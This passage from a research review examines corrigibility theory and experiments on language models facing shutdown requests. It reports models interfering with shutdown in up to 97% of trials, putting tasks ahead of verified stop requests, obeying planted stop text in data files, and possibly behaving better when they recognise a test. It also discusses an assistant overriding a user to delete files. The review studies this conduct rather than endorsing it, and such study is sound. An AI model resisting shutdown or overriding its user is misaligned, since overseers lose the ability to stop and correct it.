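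Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), explains that this holds when the person is fallible, while a robot always accepts supervision from a fully rational person. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee that an assistant will accept correction, because one with a belief of 0.99 is still uncertain and shouldn't wait for a user who errs 10% of the time.

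The follow-up concludes that designers should abandon systems that, like standard neural networks, make a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. That conclusion would apply to a language model if uncertainty about the user did not affect its choices. An implicit belief could support deference as well as an explicit one could, if the model acted on it.

Raters in RLHF usually have to say which of two replies is better, even when they find the replies impossible to compare, so they may choose one reply today and the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a rater looks irrational to the system that learns from them. In the project-folder calculation, a higher apparent error rate weakens the reason to wait, so forced choices could make people seem less worth deferring to than they are.

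### When the assistant knows more, or believes the wrong thing

The original game also assumes that the person knows how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side have private information, and finds that even an AI system helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown when both play as well as possible. Suppose the assistant has found a backup that the user has forgotten. The user would stop the deletion for fear of losing the files, so the assistant may do better to go ahead. The assistant could solve this by telling the user about the backup, and extra communication never lowers the expected payoff. But the paper also finds that adding a limited communication channel can make the AI system defer less.

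Another gap is that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An assistant that could settle the question by reading the user's email would have less reason to wait for the user.

Sven Neth raised two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI system might not value learning, and one that does might still not learn what people prefer. For example, if users approve every request out of habit, the system learns almost nothing from their approval about what they want.

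The assistant's starting beliefs can also be wrong. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with a mistaken prior about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. In an extreme case, the assistant's list of possible goals might contain only deleting and archiving. It would then assign zero probability to a user wanting the folder left alone, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise that probability.

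The block-stacking game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows that the mistake needn't be so extreme. If the robot expects the person to act alone, the person's most informative move raises the robot's belief in the right shape from b to only 2b / (1 + b). That is below one half whenever b is below 1/3, so a robot that is more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape will build it whatever the person does. Assuming that people are more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

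That game has no off switch, so "corrigible" in the paper's title means that the person's ordinary moves can change what the robot does. A chat user can write "stop", which is much clearer than placing a block. But if the assistant defers because it is uncertain about the goal, it must treat "stop" as strong evidence about that goal.

### What current training provides

Clark argues that current models lack the right kind of uncertainty. Post-training adjusts a model's behaviour to score well on a fixed reward, but it doesn't train the model to treat its objective as unknown, the way the assistant in an assistance game does. Even if a model can explain that people chose its objective, doubt about that objective may not affect its decisions.

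The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a network can learn a belief that nobody designed into it. Clark also describes a rival view, that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance in training makes models stably correctable. If so, a model could reliably accept correction without being uncertain about goals.

### Interrupting an unfinished task

The best-known experiments on shutdown gave models a simple task and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

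The rates varied widely between models and with how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were also less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

An assistant that infers goals should treat an explicit instruction to allow shutdown as nearly conclusive evidence of what the user wants, and an obedient assistant should simply follow it. A model that still interferes with shutdown 97% of the time therefore fails by both standards. The result for system prompts is especially hard to explain with a simple theory of obedience, because developers generally intend those prompts to take precedence.

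Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in 2025, using a similar set-up and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step allowed the shutdown, so investigating first counted as non-compliance. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Instructions given before the task | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
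| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid shutdown under the last two versions. When the request came after the task was finished, all three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions.

The model's written reasoning suggested the same cause. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its stated reason was that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

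Clearer instructions may not work everywhere. The original researchers also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it. Critics added that a model may resist because it recognises that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, but still give way to a strong enough instruction. If so, the clearer wording outweighed the model's motive to resist without removing it.

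Gemini complied least when it had the most reason to be unsure which of two things the user wanted. That looks like the reverse of the off-switch game, where uncertainty makes deference more attractive. However, a model that believes the user wants a puzzle solved may be acting on its best guess about the goal. Its mistake would be to trust that guess too much after receiving a message to the contrary. The clearer wording would correct this mistake, but it would also lead a model that merely follows the highest-ranking order to comply. The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it can't show whether the model is inferring the user's goal or just following the highest-ranking order.

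### Stop requests in ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in less artificial situations. They cut off a record of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what the model did next. The seven models were GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model was tested on 150 tasks or sessions, with six kinds of request inserted at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that showed whether the request came from the authorised operator.

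On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Rates varied widely between models. Qwen failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line tests, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three settings.

Another language model sorted the reasons that the models gave. The table shows each reason's share of the non-compliant responses.

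| Stated reason | Software bugs | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
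| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Some of these cases look like misunderstandings. A model that agrees to stop and then selects "postpone" may have picked the wrong option, and one that reads a warning about its budget as a deadline has misread the message. The cases where a model put its task first are more worrying, because some models did so after checking the signature and learning that the request was genuine. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after a successful check. However, a model's stated reasons don't prove what caused its behaviour, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof.

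The low rates may also be slightly too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Language models acting as judges recognised the first two kinds of test as evaluations, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means certainty. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use. The tests also can't detect a model that tries to prevent people from requesting a shutdown.

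### Doubt about who sent the request

Suspicion was the most common reason for non-compliance on command-line tasks, but it differs from doubt about the goal. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that the user wants a deletion to go ahead, and then the word "stop" appears. Of users who want the deletion, 1 in 100 would write this by mistake, and of those who don't, 95 in 100 would write it. The assistant's confidence then falls to 51% by Bayes' rule. The expected value of deleting is now about −14.5, so the assistant should stop.

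If there is also a 10% chance that somebody else planted the word, regardless of what the user wants, the belief falls only to 0.92. Deleting is still worth about 5.9, so the assistant should carry on. The assistant starts both cases equally sure of the goal, and only its trust in the message differs. A forged request is like the lightning strike in the off-switch game because neither depends on what the user wants.

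Biyani and colleagues also tested the models with no way to check a request. Without the check, non-compliance on command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi and from 0.0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. It also rose for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol, though to no more than 7.3%, and fell only for DeepSeek, from 8.5% to 6.7%. Being able to establish who was asking seems to matter a great deal, but these tests don't show how the models would respond if they were more or less uncertain about the user's goal.

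The researchers also planted shutdown requests in files and query results, where an agent should ignore them. Gemini and Grok, which had complied with nearly all genuine requests, stopped for 26 and 15 of the 32 planted ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A model that stops because of text in a data file isn't deferring to its user's knowledge of the goal. The comparison is rough at best, because each model received only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording.

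### Obedience as a rival explanation

Whether a model obeys an order to stop would depend on how clear the order is and who gave it. If the model defers because it is uncertain about the user's goal, and not only because post-training rewarded obedience, its decision would also depend on how sure it is of the goal and how often this user makes mistakes.

Some of the ShutdownMod results can be compared with these predictions. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with 0.4% of requests that described an emergency halt by a human overseer, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop. That fits obedience, since the overseer's authority is the obvious difference. But the lowest rate, 0.3%, came when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. That message gives a model that follows the user's goal a good reason to stop, even though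 it contains no order to do so. The differences are small, though, and models could have learned either response from examples.

The results for early and late requests are also inconclusive. An assistant usually learns more about a task as it works, so it could become more confident about the goal and therefore less willing to stop. On software bugs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the request came near the start of the record to 1.2% when it came near the end. But models also said more often that they were nearly finished, and a habit of completing work would produce the same increase. On command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious.

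Obedience might seem good enough for safety. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over everything else the assistant is trying to achieve. They explain that any finite weight fails because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. If obeying is worth 100 points, the assistant would ignore the instruction to finish a task worth 101. Absolute priority doesn't depend on the assistant doubting its goal, so the assistant would still stop reliably when it was confident and wrong.

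An obedient assistant also has weaknesses. It stops when told to, but obedience gives it no reason to announce a risky plan in advance, and the user may not notice until files are gone. It needs a reliable way to tell whose orders to follow. Clark cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an assistant with a good model of a fallible person serves that person better by acting on their inferred preferences than by following orders literally. That advantage disappears if the model of the person is bad, which is when people most need to be able to stop the assistant.

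None of these shutdown experiments varies the model's uncertainty about the goal, or the user's reliability, while keeping the request the same. No other well-known published experiment does so either, although one may exist. The closest evidence is that the coding agents Ji and colleagues tested asked more questions when their instructions were vaguer, but asking a question before acting is different from accepting a stop halfway through. High compliance rates alone are weak evidence that a model is uncertain about its user's goal, because a model without that uncertainty could comply just as often.

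## Experiments that would separate the views

Asking, guessing and hesitating are as hard to interpret as stopping on request, because almost any sensible behaviour could come from a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior and reward.

### What a single choice can show

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem. Applied to an assistant, the theorem concerns rules that determine what the assistant does after each message it might receive. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well for every goal the user might have and better for at least one. Under mild conditions, such as a finite list of goals, every rule that no other rule dominates is either one that a Bayesian could follow for some prior over goals or the limit of a sequence of such rules.

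In the project folder, deleting is worth 10 to a user who wants it and −40 to one who wanted an archive. Archiving is worth 4 and 10 to the same two users, and a question costs 1. "Clean up the project folder" is four times as likely to come from a user who wants deletion. An assistant that reads these words can do one of three things:

- delete, like a Bayesian whose prior on deletion was above 0.92;
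- ask, like a Bayesian whose prior was between 0.05 and 0.92;
- archive, like a Bayesian whose prior was below 0.05.

The choice reveals what a Bayesian would have to believe, but not whether the assistant believes anything.

The theorem does exclude some behaviour. An assistant that deletes for a random 80% of users and archives for the rest scores 8.8 on average with users who want deletion and −30 with users who want an archive. Asking scores 9 with both, so it dominates. But if the penalty for asking were 6, a Bayesian who believed with probability 0.893 that the user wants deletion would value deleting and archiving equally and have no reason to ask, so it could choose between them at random. A researcher who is free to set the penalty can therefore make even this assistant look Bayesian.

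### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a related problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions and contains all of a person's skill, biases and errors. They consider a machine that tries to learn what people want, but a researcher who watches an assistant is in the same position.

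They prove that every reward fits every behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Three trivial explanations fit anything an agent does:

- The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it and produces exactly this behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises it.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises it.

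Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and the trivial explanations are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of the person's biases is probably much longer, though they argue for this rather than prove it. Any good explanation also has an equally simple alternative in which the person wants the opposite and plans to fail.

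A model that deletes the old files may be confident that the user wants this, may have doubts but give little weight to mistakes, or may simply have learned to delete files after a request worded this way. People can read each other's goals because they share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. An experimenter also needs such assumptions to interpret the model's behaviour.

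### Pinning the belief down

Researchers can therefore test the claim that a model "in effect keeps a belief" in two ways. They can measure the belief separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, either by asking the model for a probability in another conversation or by using a probe. They can also fix the payoffs and check whether a single belief explains several behaviours.

Suppose the assistant asks when a question costs 3 and archives when it costs 5. With the payoffs above, its belief must lie between 0.50 and 0.83. Then the user becomes too busy to answer questions and turns on backups, so a wrong deletion is worth −2 instead of −40. If the assistant now deletes, its belief must be above 0.67. If the assistant is asked separately for its belief and reports 0.8, that fits all three choices. If it reports 0.4, no single belief explains both the report and the choices.

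This still assumes that the assistant adopts the stated payoffs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) relaxes that assumption by estimating a model's utilities from its choices and pairing them with the beliefs it reports. The method can separate losses due to wrong beliefs from those due to wrong preferences, but it describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

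### Seven tests and their predictions

Each test works best on three versions of one model: an ordinary chat model, the same model after training on conversations with hidden goals, and the ordinary model with a separate belief about the user's goals and a program that chooses actions from that belief. The table gives each view's predictions in a strong form. Someone with a milder version of a view could accept a few of the results in the other columns.

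| Change | Measure | If text prediction is enough | If an explicit belief is needed | If the training objective decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes, with the same evidence | Belief and action | The ordinary model keeps its belief and acts more cautiously | Actions hardly change until a program weighs the losses | Actions change only after training with varied losses |
| Raise the cost of asking | Number of questions | The ordinary model stops asking at about the right cost | Only the program stops at the right cost when costs are new | The trained model gets this right for costs like those it practised on |
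| Let the user correct the result | Questions plus corrections | The ordinary model acts sooner | Only the program acts sooner | The trained model acts sooner if its training conversations continued after the action |
| Add or reorder evidence | Belief after each piece | Updates are the right size, and irrelevant order has no effect | The ordinary model sticks to early guesses or drifts | Updates are right for the kinds of evidence used in training |
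| Change the belief inside the model | Questions and actions | Both change as one belief would require | They change separately or not at all | Both change, but only after training that rewarded both |
| Vary the user's reliability and the doubt about the goal | Whether the assistant waits for approval | The ordinary model responds to both | Only the program responds to both | The trained model responds if its training users varied in reliability |
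| Add an explicit belief to stronger models | Gain at equal computation | The gain shrinks towards zero | The gain remains | The gain disappears after suitable training, whatever the model's size |

### Stakes, questions and corrections

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of changed stakes, but it left out users' goals. The researchers asked each model five times for the probability of an event, such as a student who had passed none of nine courses dropping out, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and the cost of each kind of mistake. If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should step in whenever the probability is above 100 / 1,100, or about 0.09.

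When six models with at most 12 billion parameters answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. The probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 once costs appeared, beyond the normal variation between runs, although the evidence hadn't changed. In three of the models, reasoning step by step cut the contradictions to 5–8%, and fine-tuning cut them to below 2% for familiar ways of describing the payoffs.

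That favours the view that training is the deciding factor, at least for small models. However, Yamin and colleagues also withheld a cost in half of the cases, so no decision was justified in those cases. Five of the six models did best overall as a pair of specialists, one trained to spot missing costs and the other to decide. Separating these two steps may therefore help even after training.

A better test would vary both the stakes and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, because a model could learn to be careful around the word "permanent" without any belief about the user. In the project folder example, making deletion permanent raises the value of an answer by 2.4 when the assistant is 80% sure of the goal, but by only about 0.4 when it is 99% sure. A learned reaction to the word would be about equally strong in both cases.

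*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on people. In one experiment, 125 participants chose how a bartender should answer "What drinks do you have?" They chose a clarifying question more often when customers were equally likely to want either of two kinds of drink than when one kind was almost certain, but only if the list of drinks was long. With a short list, they tended to respond to uncertainty by naming every drink. In another experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following a request. Some uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and more uncertainty raised it no further. A more serious potential mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added about 4 points. Since people react to the stakes fairly weakly, a model shouldn't fail this test for falling short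 of the exact calculation.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) is a useful template for penalizing questions. It set the penalty for a question at 1, 3, 6 or 10 for open vision-language models, and in one variant let them read the robot's instruments for a penalty of 0.5 instead. That option shows whether a model asks because it needs information from this person in particular or from any source. But the models were uncertain about a robot's failure, not a person's goal, and the human's answers were scripted.

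Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest to testing corrections with REVOIR, which asked fewer questions once the user could reject its answer. But they did not include real users, and they varied only whether a correction was possible. Varying the penalty for a correction would be more informative. If a question carries a penalty of 1, the assistant should delete first when a correction carries a penalty of 2. If the correction penalty is 10, deleting first is worth only 8, and the assistant should ask.

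### Evidence and beliefs inside the model

Tests that reorder evidence need observations whose order carries no information, such as a user's choices in five unrelated folders. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues shuffled the rounds of the flight task but measured only the accuracy of the recommendations. A model can recommend the same flight with 0.6 or 0.9 confidence, and the difference matters when it can also ask the user questions.

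The same researchers came closest to changing a belief inside the model and observing the effect. Their version of Gemma could only recommend a flight, so they couldn't see whether an injected belief also changed its questions. With the project folder's payoffs and a penalty of 4 for asking a question, the assistant should archive when its belief in deletion is 0.5, ask at 0.8 and delete at 0.99. If a researcher gradually strengthens that belief, questions should appear and then disappear. An edit that only suppresses questions or only encourages deletion wouldn't produce this pattern. The pattern would be the strongest evidence that the model uses a belief as an assistance game requires, though it would count for much less if the researcher had to pick the edit's layer and strength after seeing the results.

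### Reliable and unreliable users

To test deference, a researcher could show the assistant a record of the user's past approvals, with errors in either 2% or 10% of them, and make the request either fairly clear or very clear. In the project folder example, if the assistant is 80% confident that the user wants the deletion, waiting for approval is better than deleting at once with either user. At 99% confidence, waiting is better only with the user who makes errors 2% of the time. An assistant that defers for the reason given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues should therefore wait in three of the four cases, while one that waits because its training rewarded waiting should wait in all four.

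Biyani and colleagues came closest with ShutdownMod, which varied the wording, the timing and the means of checking a request. They did not vary the assistant's doubt about the goal or the user's reliability. Their method would suit the new test because it replays the same recorded history to every model and changes only what comes next. The researcher would also have to ensure the user knows everything the assistant knows. Otherwise the assistant might have a good reason to avoid shutdown, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

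To pass this test, a model must go ahead without approval in the fourth case, so some developers may prefer a model that fails. The theory is also less settled for long relationships, in which an assistant would learn from experience how reliable a person is. Benavoli and colleagues leave that repeated version of the game to future work.

### Whether the gain shrinks

Existing results are mixed on whether explicit beliefs help stronger models. REVOIR's advantage in answer quality grew with larger models, but calculations that had helped weaker models in Battleship did not significantly improve GPT-5's performance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest to the required test by trying REVOIR on several models, but they didn't set out to measure how the gain changes with model strength.

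The language model makes all of REVOIR's estimates, so a stronger model improves both sides of the comparison. If the gain stays constant as the model gets stronger, that could mean the explicit belief is still necessary, or only that its estimates improved too. Repeating the test with the estimates held fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

Experiments also need to control for the extra computation. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers let an ordinary reasoning agent answer several times, take a majority vote on whether to ask, and keep the best reply. This agent beat REVOIR's medium and high settings only by using up to two to four times as many tokens, which suggests that computation alone doesn't explain REVOIR's advantage. Nobody has yet run the same comparison across a range of strong models, with and without training on hidden goals.

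### Learned phrases

A model can learn to write "I'm about 70% sure" without using the number for anything. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never declined, even when told to base the decision on their confidence.

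Wang and colleagues then applied the correct rule to the confidence each model had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 nano's score, on a scale adjusted for the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. But declining every question would have scored 0, more than any of the ten models scored with the rule. The improvement therefore shows that the models should have answered fewer questions, not that their stated confidence was good enough for choosing which ones to answer.

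Tests should therefore score a model's actions rather than its descriptions of its doubts. In ShutdownMod, only 17% of non-compliant responses on software bugs and 29% on command-line tasks used the options to postpone or refuse. Most of the others issued more commands.

Varying the wording also helps separate the views. Yamin and colleagues described the same payoffs in eight ways and replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about an intervention taking 45 minutes. Models trained to answer directly still got 16–43% of decisions wrong when a whole class of descriptions was absent from their training, so they had partly learned the format.

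### Recognising a test

A prompt that sets the loss from a wrong deletion at 40 points looks like a test, and a model may ask questions because it expects tests to reward them. Biyani and colleagues add that scenarios from public benchmarks can end up in training data. Their replays of real developer sessions were harder to recognise. A researcher could make the stakes similarly realistic by adding a backup to the folder instead of stating a number.

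Comparing conditions within one test removes part of the problem. If a model recognises the test equally often with and without the backup, recognition alone can't explain why it asks more in one condition. But a model that recognises the test might work out which difference the researcher is looking for.

### Simulated users

An artificial user can reveal the goal so fully that an assistant needs little skill at inferring it or choosing questions. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models asked about a person's true goals, and another model, DeepSeek, answered as the user. Its answers varied in quality and commonly listed every part of the goal outright.

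The hidden goal can also be wrong from the start. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a profile extracted from a real conversation in which a user asked for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor. The assistant suggested two models, and the profile recorded both as the user's requirements. A new assistant that chose equally good alternatives would seem to have misread the user.

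Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sensibly made REVOIR's internal model of the user different from the simulator that tested it. They also tried an inattentive simulated user, and REVOIR still performed reasonably well. For the tests of stakes and deference, people could privately write down what they want before the conversation and judge the result against that note afterwards. This would be slow and expensive, and people sometimes change their minds halfway through, but the goal would not come from the assistant or another language model.
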